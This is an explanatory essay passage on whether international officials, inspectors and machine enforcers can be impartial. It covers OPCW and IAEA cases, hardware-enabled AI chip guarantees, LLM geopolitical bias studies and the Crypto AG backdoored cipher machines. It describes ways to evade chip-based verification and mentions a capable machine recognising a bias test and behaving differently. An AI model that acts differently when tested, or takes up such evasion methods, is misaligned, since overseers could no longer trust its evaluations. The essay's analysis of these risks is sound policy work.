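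These figures show who gets the jobs but give little evidence of what they do in them. A Danish official does not necessarily agree with how Denmark votes. Even if a department's work suited the country its head came from, that would be weak evidence of bias, because governments compete hardest for posts in fields where they already spend money and have influence. A convincing test would need to compare officials of different nationalities handling similar matters, but each department has only one head.

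In interviews for *Behind closed doors* (2024), UN officials described how member states use their financial contributions, personal networks and the training of future candidates to shape appointments. The study concluded that this influence subtly affects policy and access to sensitive information as well as staffing. Officials are well placed to notice such influence, though they may also be inclined to attribute a rival's promotion to it.

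A survey Parizek conducted in July 2019 matters more for the trust claim than for the motive claim. He asked 306 staff of UN bodies, from more than 100 countries, to compare international staff in local offices with staff from the host country. Respondents thought international staff were more impartial towards local groups, and that local staff were better at winning the host country's trust. These are the staff's own opinions, and respondents often disagreed with each other. Still, their answers suggest that being impartial and being trusted are different things, and that an organisation may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

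### Who dropped the chlorine on Douma?

Inspectors offer a different test of impartiality, because later evidence sometimes shows whether they were right. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated reports of poison gas throughout Syria's civil war. At first its fact-finding mission could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation say who was responsible. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, opposed this and argued that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could assign blame.

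The most disputed case was an attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. In January 2023 the OPCW's investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings, killing 43 people they could name. They used 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and models of how the gas spread and the cylinders fell.

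Syria and Russia said that opponents of the government had staged the scene. They could also cite dissent within the OPCW. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had worked on the case, wrote in an assessment leaked in 2019 that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand. A second former inspector complained that his superiors had suppressed doubts about the chemistry. The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leaks, which found in 2020 that neither man had seen all the evidence. That is a reasonable but limited answer, because the inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality, and people who already think the OPCW biased will not be convinced by its investigation of its own critics. The 2023 report dealt with the staging theory directly and rejected it.

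Soon after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, three medical workers who had treated patients in Douma said that his officials had coerced them into denying that there was a gas attack. This removes some of the evidence that the attack was staged. Their statements do not by themselves establish who dropped the cylinders, and witnesses may want to please the new rulers as much as they did the old ones. But the evidence that has emerged since Assad's fall has tended to support the inspectors.

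The OPCW also blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack in 2015. This is weak evidence of balance, because Russia and the Western powers were all fighting that group and none of them minded the finding.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its head, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, reported on 31 May 2025 that Iran had once used nuclear material at three undeclared sites, as part of a programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. In the same report, Grossi said that the agency had no credible indications of an ongoing undeclared programme of that kind.

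On 12 June the agency's 35-state board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

Iran called the report political and said it relied on forged Israeli material. After the bombing began, its foreign ministry accused Grossi of making the agency a partner in aggression. He said in interviews that week that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iranian officials replied that he had said so too late. Iran then suspended co-operation, and the inspectors left in early July.

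The parts of the report that outsiders could check have held up fairly well. Iran did not deny having the enriched uranium, and in September its foreign minister said the material lay under the rubble of the bombed plants. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, which is consistent with the agency's caution on that point. The findings about the old sites are harder to check. Some of the leads came from documents that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran, so Iran had a fair point about where the inquiry started. The agency's own inspectors then found particles of processed uranium at the sites, and Iran suggested that saboteurs might have left them. Nobody outside the agency has settled that question, and at the end of 2025 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants.

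Much of Iran's anger was about the report's effect, since an enemy could use the report whether or not it was true. Lumumba's supporters had made a similar complaint about ONUC. Grossi could hardly have avoided the problem, because withholding an accurate report because Israel might exploit it would have favoured Iran.

Western governments have also attacked the agency's inspectors, and in one case the accuser's own evidence later cleared them. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said the agency was wrong. After the invasion, an American-led survey group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

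### Eight candidates and five vetoes

In 2026 Grossi was reporting on Iran while running for Secretary-General, a post for which he needed the consent of five powers that disagreed about Iran. This would have been awkward for anyone, however honest.

Candidates for Secretary-General had to publish a statement of their aims and disclose who was funding their campaigns, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. They also answered questions in public sessions. The Security Council then took secret straw polls, in which each member could encourage a candidate, discourage one or express no opinion.

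In the sixth poll, on 16 October, the permanent members used ballots of a different colour, which made likely vetoes visible. None of the seven candidates had the support of all five (ABC News, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*, 2026). Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, withdrew the next day. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, was a new candidate in the seventh poll (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). In the ninth poll, on 20 November, at least two permanent members reportedly opposed each of the eight candidates, according to unofficial results (Arete News, *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes*, 2026). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told candidates without enough support to step aside (Massoud, *UN Security Council's ninth straw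 poll brings no resolution*, 2026).

The tenth poll, on 30 November, changed the order a little but produced no winner. ABC News gave these results, based on leaks:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
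| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

António Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and the Charter still does not say what happens if the Council has not chosen a successor by then. Waltz spoke of "contingency plans", and some diplomats thought an under-secretary-general might have to act as caretaker, as nearly happened in 1961.

Grossi had nine encouraging votes at the end of October and seven a month later. The Council does not disclose who voted which way, so it is unclear whether his work on Iran explains his poor result. Members may have had other reasons, such as preferring another candidate. A discouraging vote can also be a bargaining move, so the deadlock does not prove that two powers thought Grynspan partial.

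The need to avoid a veto both helps and harms a Secretary-General's independence. It keeps out anyone whom a permanent member regards as a rival's agent, which gives each of the five some of the protection Khrushchev wanted. But it also favours people who have never annoyed a great power, so officials who hope for the job have a reason to avoid doing so. The incentive continues in office, because a Secretary-General who wants a second term needs the same five again. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other fourteen members of the Security Council supported. A single, longer term would remove the pressure to seek reappointment, though candidates would still face pressure to make promises before they are appointed.

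### Motives, trust and standards

This record supports Khrushchev's claim about trust better than his other two. The OPCW's report did not persuade Assad's government, and the IAEA's did not persuade Iran's. Further evidence either came too late to help or came from people the accused had no reason to believe. But the claim that rivals can never trust a single official is too strong. The permanent members have agreed on nine Secretaries-General, and states with a great deal at stake still take their disputes to the Court. Trust seems to fail mainly when an official's finding could threaten a government's security or survival, which was the situation that worried Khrushchev.

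The claim about motives is partly right. Loyalties do show up in judges' votes, most clearly when a government has picked the judge for the case. This is a reason to keep governments out of appointments, so it supports Hammarskjöld's design at least as much as it undermines it. Later evidence from Syria and Iraq suggests that the inspectors' findings were broadly correct, whatever the inspectors may have wanted to find.

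The standards claim has the least support. Syria and Russia denied that Syria had used chlorine as a weapon, but they did not defend its use. Iran did dispute what it owed the agency, so that disagreement was partly about the rule itself. The clearest evidence comes from the Court. In Ma and Guo's sample, a judge voted against the state that had appointed him in only four cases, and all four decisions were unanimous. Lawyers from every bloc, including one chosen by the losing side, had therefore read the law the same way.

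## The case for a machine as the impartial enforcer

Khrushchev's remark about saints and Hammarskjöld's reply about integrity were both about people. A troika, an independent Secretary-General and a chief with advisers all leave the decisions to people, who have nationalities, careers and friends. A machine enforcer is an automated system that detects or acts against breaches of an agreement between states, under rules fixed in advance, and it would have none of these ties. Recent proposals for such systems mostly concern agreements to limit artificial intelligence, but the argument for them applies to any agreement that rivals do not trust each other to keep.

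### No passport and no career

A machine does not seek reappointment and has no home government to return to. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper on how advanced AI could make institutions last for a very long time, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) pointed out that most people will always have desires besides the job, such as survival or status. Designers could in principle build an AI system that pursues its assigned goal more single-mindedly. The three also concede that people currently know less about how to predict and control advanced AI systems than about how to predict and control each other. That matters much less for a simple device, such as a chip that counts operations and stops at a limit, because it has no sympathies.

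Governments can also test a machine in ways they cannot test an official. They could give it the same case file twice, with the names of the accused state and its rival swapped, and see whether the verdict changes. They could repeat this thousands of times, using copies with no memory of earlier trials. Ma and Guo needed twelve years of votes to estimate how much international judges favour the states that appointed them. Testing might detect a similar bias in a machine in an afternoon, unless the machine was capable enough to recognise the test and behave differently.

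A machine could also be easier for rivals to trust. Soviet leaders could not see into Hammarskjöld's mind, but each rival could keep a copy of the machine and run it on the evidence in a dispute. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper, argued in a 2024 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI could be more transparent than people, so rivals could prove to one another how a system works. His interviewer suggested that a rival with all the training data could retrain the model from scratch and check that the result matched. Shulman thought this too optimistic, because people have managed to hide flaws in open-source software. The question of who would design and check the machine is a serious objection to the whole idea.

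The standards claim is harder to answer with a machine, because governments must agree on a rule before a machine can apply it to everybody. Khrushchev's argument also depended on the Secretary-General having discretion. If a rule settles every case, the enforcer's loyalties can't affect the outcome, whether the enforcer is a person or a machine. The case for a machine therefore depends on how much the rule leaves open, which varies with the job.

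### Detecting, judging and acting

An enforcer may have to find out what a state has done, decide whether it breaks the agreement, and respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps these jobs separate. Its inspectors report to its board, the board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions or use force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Hammarskjöld was involved in all three jobs in the Congo, where his representatives reported the facts, he interpreted the mandate, and his troops held the airports.

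Machines are best suited to detection. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, the nuclear agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That averages two or three per facility, whereas a sensor or a chip can monitor continuously.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten ways to detect a forbidden AI training run or data centre. Governments could use five of them without the suspect's permission: satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three others are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. In the last two, the chips themselves could report their location or send a notice when somebody uses them for a forbidden purpose. A determined state could evade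 any one method, for example by putting a data centre underground, hiding its electricity use inside a power plant, or making its own chips so that customs officers have nothing to record. Wasil and colleagues expect a combination to work better because evading several methods at once is harder.

Judging is harder to automate, because it means matching facts to words that governments may have left vague on purpose. Acting carries the greatest risk, because a mistaken use of force may be impossible to reverse, while a false report does limited damage if somebody checks it.

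### Chips that report and chips that block

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described in detail how hardware might do some of each job. Companies and governments train and run the most powerful AI models on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Under the proposal, each device would also contain a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could give outsiders reliable evidence of what the AI chip had done. A developer could prove, for instance, that a training run stayed within an agreed size while keeping its data and exact methods secret. The processor could also block some uses of the chip.

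Aarne and Petrie describe two main kinds of international agreement that could use such chips. One is a verification-based agreement, in which states agree on certain norms for developing AI and use the chips to show that they are keeping to them. Nothing in the hardware stops a state from breaking a norm or refusing to give evidence. Other governments would have to judge whether a state had done so and retaliate by other means, probably including giving up the norms themselves.

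In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips also enforce the rules. For example, a chip might be unable to train a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. No government could change the rules on its own, because the chips would accept new rules only with the cryptographic signatures of all the approvers, who would probably be major states or groups of states. A government could start making unrestricted chips again, but that would take time and give others a chance to react.

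The signatures give each approver a veto, as Khrushchev wanted, but only over changes to the rules. An approver could not stop the chips from applying an existing rule to its own data centres, whereas the Soviet member of the proposed test-ban council could have vetoed an inspection. This difference would remove much of the American objection to the troika.

Approvers would regain a veto whenever the rules expired. Each version would last perhaps three months, so that everybody had to install the latest one, and chips without a valid version would lock down. An approver could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by not signing, and it would have strong leverage if it had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules. But with three approvers, any two could refuse an extension to extract concessions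 from the third, much as two members of a troika could have combined against the third under majority rule.

Chips could also require operating licences that somebody renews regularly. Whoever issues the licences could disable a particular user's chips, which might help if some had gone missing. But this power restores the discretion that a machine was supposed to remove. To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie would let a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running, so all of those states would have to agree to disable it.

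Would rivals keep to such an agreement? Aarne and Petrie tested this with a simple model of two states. Life under the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, and winning an uncontrolled AI race is worth U. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that harms both sides, which the race causes with probability P. If the first state to cheat goes on to win with probability W, provided there is no catastrophe, then cheating is worth

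U × (1 − P) × W,

and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. With U at 1.5 and P at 0.1, cheating pays only if W is above 0.74. Quick detection should keep W near 0.5, since the other side can start racing almost immediately, and cheating is then worth only about 0.68. The result is sensitive to ambition, however. If winning is worth 2, cheating pays once W is above 0.56.

A high enough risk of catastrophe would make cheating not worth it even for a state that was sure to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U, where U is how much the state values winning, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U. The two are equal when U is 2. When U is 4, the correct threshold is 75 per cent rather than 25, so a government that badly wants to win is harder to deter than they suggest.

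Verification partly answers the trust claim, because neither state has to believe that the other is honest. Each still has to trust the chips to reveal cheating in time. Aarne and Petrie also conclude that verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset. A state that caught its rival cheating under a verification agreement could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. Under a ruleset, its chips would keep restricting it while a rival that had evaded the rules pulled ahead.

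### An AI system that rivals build together

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered a far more powerful enforcer. States that disagree about values but can accept a compromise on some goals might together design AI systems that embody the compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. This would address what political scientists call a commitment problem, which arises because a state may sincerely promise something today but cannot guarantee that it will still want to keep the promise when it is stronger. One goal they say such a system could preserve is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

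They also discussed how to keep the system faithful to the compromise. When a new kind of case came up, its operators could start a fresh copy that still had the original values, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask it to decide. The operators could also brief several copies differently and compare the answers, or take a majority vote among many systems to cancel out random errors. All of this assumes that AI can do any task at least as well as a person and that its designers can give it the goals they intend. The paper claims that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them.

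Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 give machines less to do. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) calls for a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article on how rivals could warn each other of dangerous advances, proposes that AI laboratories and operators of large computing clusters be required to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records. The article acknowledges that a state with a decisive lead would have no reason to join.

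Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, proposed something closer to mutual hostage-taking. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026, an agreement between the United States and China should be reversible. If it broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since the deal, for instance with kill switches. A government would give the order and a machine would carry it out. Each side would enforce the agreement for itself, so neither would have to trust an impartial enforcer, but either might destroy the other's capacity by mistake or out of malice.

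### What the United States and China said in November 2026

A machine that acts alone would also have to fit what the two leading AI powers say about human control. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him adding that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

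The Chinese government wrote in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America noted that no written statement released afterwards mentioned the military agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

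Even the main term is unclear. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen they discussed super intelligence but not how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

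Taken literally, Bessent's words would rule out an AI system that could order air strikes against a state that broke a treaty, including the armed enforcer that Finnveden and his co-authors imagined. They would still allow a machine to detect and report breaches. A chip that blocks an oversized training run is harder to classify. It acts without human approval, but it is far from a superintelligence, and stopping a computation in a commercial data centre is not obviously a military action, though it might be in an army's data centre.

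The Chinese phrase is broader because it also covers non-military uses, but it doesn't specify which humans should have control. Under a ruleset-based agreement, people would write and sign the rules, but no single government could override the rules in an emergency. If a person had to approve each action instead, their job would be much the same as that of the official Khrushchev distrusted, and the other side would want to know where they came from.

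An international enforcer looks unlikely any time soon. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart the two leaders were on global AI regulation.

### Illustration: a machine with the Congo mandate

Suppose the Security Council had assigned a machine, instead of Hammarskjöld, to carry out its resolution of 14 July 1960. The machine receives every report from the Congo, has no sympathy for any side, and issues ONUC's orders. It must provide military assistance "in consultation with the Government" until the Government judges that the Congo's own forces can do their job.

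At first the machine can easily identify the Government, because Kasavubu and Lumumba asked for help together. On the evening of 5 September, each declares that the other no longer holds office. The machine's instructions were written for one Government, and there are now two. Kasavubu asks the UN to close every airfield, while Lumumba has Soviet aircraft that could bring his supporters from Stanleyville to the capital.

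The machine's designers could have programmed it to stop whenever a term in its instructions no longer had a clear meaning, but someone has to define stopping, and the definition affects who benefits. If ONUC gives no new orders, the airports stay open, which helps Lumumba. If it freezes all movement, the airports close, as Kasavubu asked. If its soldiers go home, Tshombe probably gains most, since he keeps Katanga and his Belgian officers, while whoever commands the garrison in the capital takes control there.

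The machine could instead refer the question back to the member states, as Hammarskjöld agreed an official should do whenever he can. But a veto blocked the Council in September, and the General Assembly's new mandate did not specify which government it referred to, so the machine would have received no answer. The Assembly came closest to answering when it seated Kasavubu's delegation, 78 days after the split, and the machine would have needed some rule for the airports in the meantime. Referring the question back therefore amounts to stopping until a majority of states picks a winner, and stopping also involves choices. The delay would have helped Mobutu, who seized power nine days after the split, and the eventual answer would have helped Kasavubu.

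Finally, the machine could choose a reading of "the Government". Its designers might have given it any of these rules:

| The Government is ... | Whom the rule favours after 5 September |
|---|---|
| whoever the president has appointed | Kasavubu, who has named Ileo |
| whoever has the support of parliament | Lumumba, at least until Kasavubu suspends parliament on 14 September |
| both leaders who signed the original request, acting together | nobody directly, since each can block the other, so the result depends on what ONUC does by default |
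| whoever controls the capital | Mobutu, from 14 September |

None of these rules mentions a person, and a machine could apply any of them with perfect consistency. It would pass the test of exchanging the names. If Lumumba had been president and Kasavubu prime minister, the first rule would have favoured Lumumba. The machine would have no bias in the sense of the motive claim, but its rule could still decide who governed the Congo. Both superpowers would have known which rule it applied, and the one whose side lost would have called the rule partial.

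A more capable machine might try to work out what the Council had meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an AI system could spend a long time asking an institution's founders how it should treat difficult cases. But the Council's members disagreed about the meaning of their own decisions, as the Soviet and British delegates did over Katanga in August. A system that had learned both men's views perfectly would have had two conflicting answers. Consulting more copies of the system would not help, because a majority vote among copies removes random errors, and the delegates' disagreement was not an error.

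The machine's one advantage over Hammarskjöld would have been that its rule for a divided government existed before the government divided. In July, Washington and Moscow did not know which rule would suit them, so they might have agreed on one. But they would have had to foresee the problem, and Congolese politicians could also have read the rule. Under the first rule, Kasavubu would have known that dismissing Lumumba would bring UN forces over to his side, and he might have done it sooner.

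### Limits that a machine can count

The designers of AI chips face a similar difficulty. Aarne and Petrie doubt that any ruleset could simply forbid malicious use, because malice usually depends on what somebody does with a result. The owner of a computer system and an attacker may run the same computation to look for its weaknesses. They also doubt that a chip could tell whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

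A limit on a measurable quantity avoids most of this. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2024 according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues. A chip can count its operations, add them to the counts from the other chips in the run, and stop when the total reaches the limit. Enforcing the limit this way does not require determining who owns the data centre, what the model is for, or which of two men is the lawful prime minister.

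Arms control treaties have long relied on rules that inspectors can apply by measuring. Under START I, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, inspectors kept permanent watch at certain facilities and checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold a restricted item. An American inspector, a Russian inspector and a machine should all agree on whether a container is big enough, because its size can be measured.

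Some discretion remains even here. A developer could split one large run into two smaller ones, starting the second from the model the first produced, so the agreement must define what a run is and which chips count. Negotiators can settle such questions by convention. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The convention was inaccurate, but nobody had to exercise judgement to apply it.

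NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, rejects the whole comparison. It argues that counting and capping suits weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability for which states compete through computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a fair warning against treating an AI model like a missile. But inspectors can count computing power, factories and energy, so the objection is stronger against limits on what AI can do than against limits on what goes into it.

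The more serious weakness of a fixed limit is that better methods can defeat its purpose. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented figure), then after two years a run of 10²⁵ operations could achieve what used to take 9 × 10²⁵. The chips would still enforce the agreed number, but it would no longer restrain what the states meant it to restrain. Governments would have to lower the limit, and those doing well under the old one might refuse. At least they would make this choice themselves, in the open, rather than leave it to an official in the middle of a crisis.

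A clear limit also does not stop a state from leaving. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, having already halted inspections. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, Vladimir Putin mainly blamed Western support for Ukraine, which was unrelated to how warheads were counted. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

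Khrushchev would probably also have complained about the loss of control. He objected to "the will of a third party" even in the test-ban plan, where fixed criteria left the Administrator little discretion. A counting machine has no will, but a government that let one control its data centres would still give up the power to decide for itself when to stop.

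## The objection that a machine moves partiality to its designers

Khrushchev could have answered an offer of a machine enforcer with most of his speech of 3 October 1960. Somebody has to build the machine, and engineers are no more saintly than officials. With a designer in the official's place, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine enforcer applies an agreement in the way its designers built it to.
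2. The text of the agreement leaves the designers choices.
3. The states that signed it have conflicting interests in those choices.
4. Designers have loyalties, and their loyalties sway the design.
5. Rivals can never all be confident that a design is impartial, even if it is.
6. Rivals share no standard by which they could call one design impartial.
7. Once the machine can shut down a data centre or direct troops, a partial design can cost a state its security.
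8. So no state can safely accept a machine that somebody else designed.

Premises 4, 5 and 6 repeat the claims about motive, trust and standards, and replacing officials with designers refutes none of them. But designers make their choices earlier than officials do. Cordier knew whose aircraft might land in the Congo when he closed its airports. An engineer who had written a rule about airports a year before could not have known which Congolese politician it would hurt. He could still have favoured his own side more generally, for instance with a rule that grounded foreign aircraft but ignored foreign officers already in the country.

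A partial design can also do more damage than a partial official. Governments can criticise an official after one bad decision and watch what he does next. A flaw in a machine biases every similar case in the same direction. The machine may still look fair for years because it treats like cases alike.

### Where people still choose

Somebody has to write the rules, and the Congo example showed that four reasonable definitions of "the Government" would have favoured different men. Even a numerical rule can favour one side. A limit on the size of AI training runs most restricts the state with the most chips, and has much less effect on a state that is good at getting results from small runs.

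If the machine learns from examples, somebody has to select and label them. Suppose engineers train a system to recognise secret data centres in satellite pictures, and nearly all their examples come from China because they have few pictures of secret American sites. The system will probably be better at finding Chinese sites than American ones, although nobody intended this.

Hardware also gives its manufacturer opportunities to favor one side. A chip can prove where it is by answering signals with a secret cryptographic key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A manufacturer that installs the keys might be able to keep copies.

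A machine that is fair at first can become partial after an update. Its fairness also depends on the people who run it and supply its evidence. Iran complained that the nuclear agency's inquiries began with documents from Israel. A machine that received pictures only from American satellites would invite the same complaint, because it might apply one rule to every country and still find violations mostly by America's rivals.

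The states must also decide who can switch the machine off. If only one state can, the machine restrains only the others. If every state can, each has something like the veto that Moscow wanted over test-ban inspections, because a state that comes under suspicion can immediately turn the machine off. If nobody can, the states have to live with any mistake in the design.

### Do AI models lean towards the countries that built them?

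Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer some evidence on whether a machine's origin affects its answers. *Echoes of Power* (2025) put 50 questions about international affairs to ChatGPT, an American system, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one. Each system's answers reflected the interests and outlook of its home country. But because the study tested only one system from each country, the differences could have come from the companies rather than their nationality.

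Chatbots also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which can look like a political opinion. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, controlled for this by asking every question in two opposite forms. They might ask whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then swap "preserve" and "undermine". If a model agrees both times, its answers cancel out.

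Their study, since revised to cover newer models, compared five Chinese models, five American ones and a European one on seven topics. They asked each version of each question 64 times, in English and Mandarin, and collected 19,712 answers. They scored these from −2, the most favourable to China, to +2, the most favourable to the United States.

All five Chinese models leaned towards China, with an average of −0.75. The American models averaged +0.12 and ranged from −0.28 to +0.52, so some leaned slightly towards China themselves. The European model, Mistral, came out close to zero. The gap between the American and Chinese models depended heavily on the subject:

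| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Belt and Road, China's overseas building programme | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Dominance of the dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |

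The models disagreed most about territory and sovereignty, the subjects on which an enforcer would most need both governments' trust. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the result would be hard to dismiss as American propaganda.

The language of the question mattered about as much as the country of origin. All 11 models moved towards China when the researchers switched from English to Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. Switching to Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so the effect is mostly specific to Mandarin. American companies presumably did not want their models to favour China in Mandarin. The models most likely absorbed the views common in Mandarin texts, so a machine can favour one side without a partisan designer.

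Guey and colleagues treat the link with national origin as an association, because they tested only one model from most companies and could not separate a company's country from its methods. The zero on their scale is also only the midpoint between two poles that they chose. Neither government has agreed that the midpoint on Taiwan is the impartial answer, so the scores show that the models differ but not which one is right.

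An enforcer would not normally have to give its opinion of Taiwan. Its work would be closer to another task in the study, classifying what a text means. The researchers used an American model to classify the tested models' 1,505 free-text answers, then checked its work with a Chinese model, which gave the same classification 97.9 per cent of the time. Models from rival countries can therefore agree about what a text says while disagreeing about the politics in it. That is encouraging for an enforcer with a narrow job, although the remaining 2 per cent, about 30 answers, could include the cases that matter most.

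### The neutral company that two spy agencies owned

The history of Crypto AG shows that designers can deliberately make a machine favour one side. The company, based near Zug in Switzerland, sold machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly became its joint owners. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on both agencies' internal histories. More than 120 countries bought the machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and Argentina. In the 1980s the company's devices sometimes accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read.

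Swiss neutrality was part of the attraction. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that a 2020 parliamentary inquiry found Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993 and later shared in the results. The ministers then in office learned of it only in 2019. Sweden, Hammarskjöld's neutral country, had known from the beginning. Its intelligence service recommended the mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, who helped the agencies weaken the machines from inside the company.

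The company made secure and less secure versions of one early model, and NATO countries and Switzerland received the secure ones, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020). The Americans later wanted to sell the rigged equipment to almost anyone they could deceive, including allies, which appalled some of their German partners.

Testing the finished product gave customers little protection. The agencies required that the weaknesses be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that any weakness found could be mistaken for human error. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages to Britain during the Falklands War. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, held him for nine months, and then resumed its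 purchases almost at once.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they rightly suspected its ties to the West, and their suspicion protected them. The best evidence in this story for the trust claim is that governments that accepted a supplier's neutral nationality as a guarantee did worse than those that did not. Miller also lists the United Nations among Crypto AG's customers. Even an impartial official who sent confidential messages on a rigged machine could have kept few secrets from Washington.

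But the Crypto AG case involved a secret design, and people who could examine the design did notice problems. Two of the company's researchers, Mengia Caflisch and a colleague named Spoerndli, found they could break one device by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original. Caflisch later designed an encryption method so strong that American officials feared they could not break it. Managers stopped production after 50 machines and sold those to banks. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him.

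These engineers were competent enough to check the machines, but they worked for the people who wanted the flaws. If some of them had worked for Iran or India, a manager in Zug could not have silenced them so easily. This suggests a reply to the designer objection, that rivals should build the machine together and each send its own engineers to check it.

### How to check a warhead without seeing it

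Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on equipment that all parties to an inspection can trust. Most arms control treaties have limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. Warheads are harder to verify, because a detector good enough to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead also picks up clues about how the warhead works. No nuclear power wants to give a rival those clues, and giving them to a country without nuclear weapons could break the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

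An information barrier is a device between the detector and the inspector. It processes the measurements and shows only whether the object passes or fails a test that both sides agreed on beforehand. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* says that both parties must have full confidence in the device. The host worries that it will leak secrets, while the inspector worries that it will pass anything the host presents.

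Joint design deals with both worries at first, since each side can examine every part before the box is finished. But the box then has to go into a weapons plant, where the host controls access, and anyone who is alone with it might alter it.

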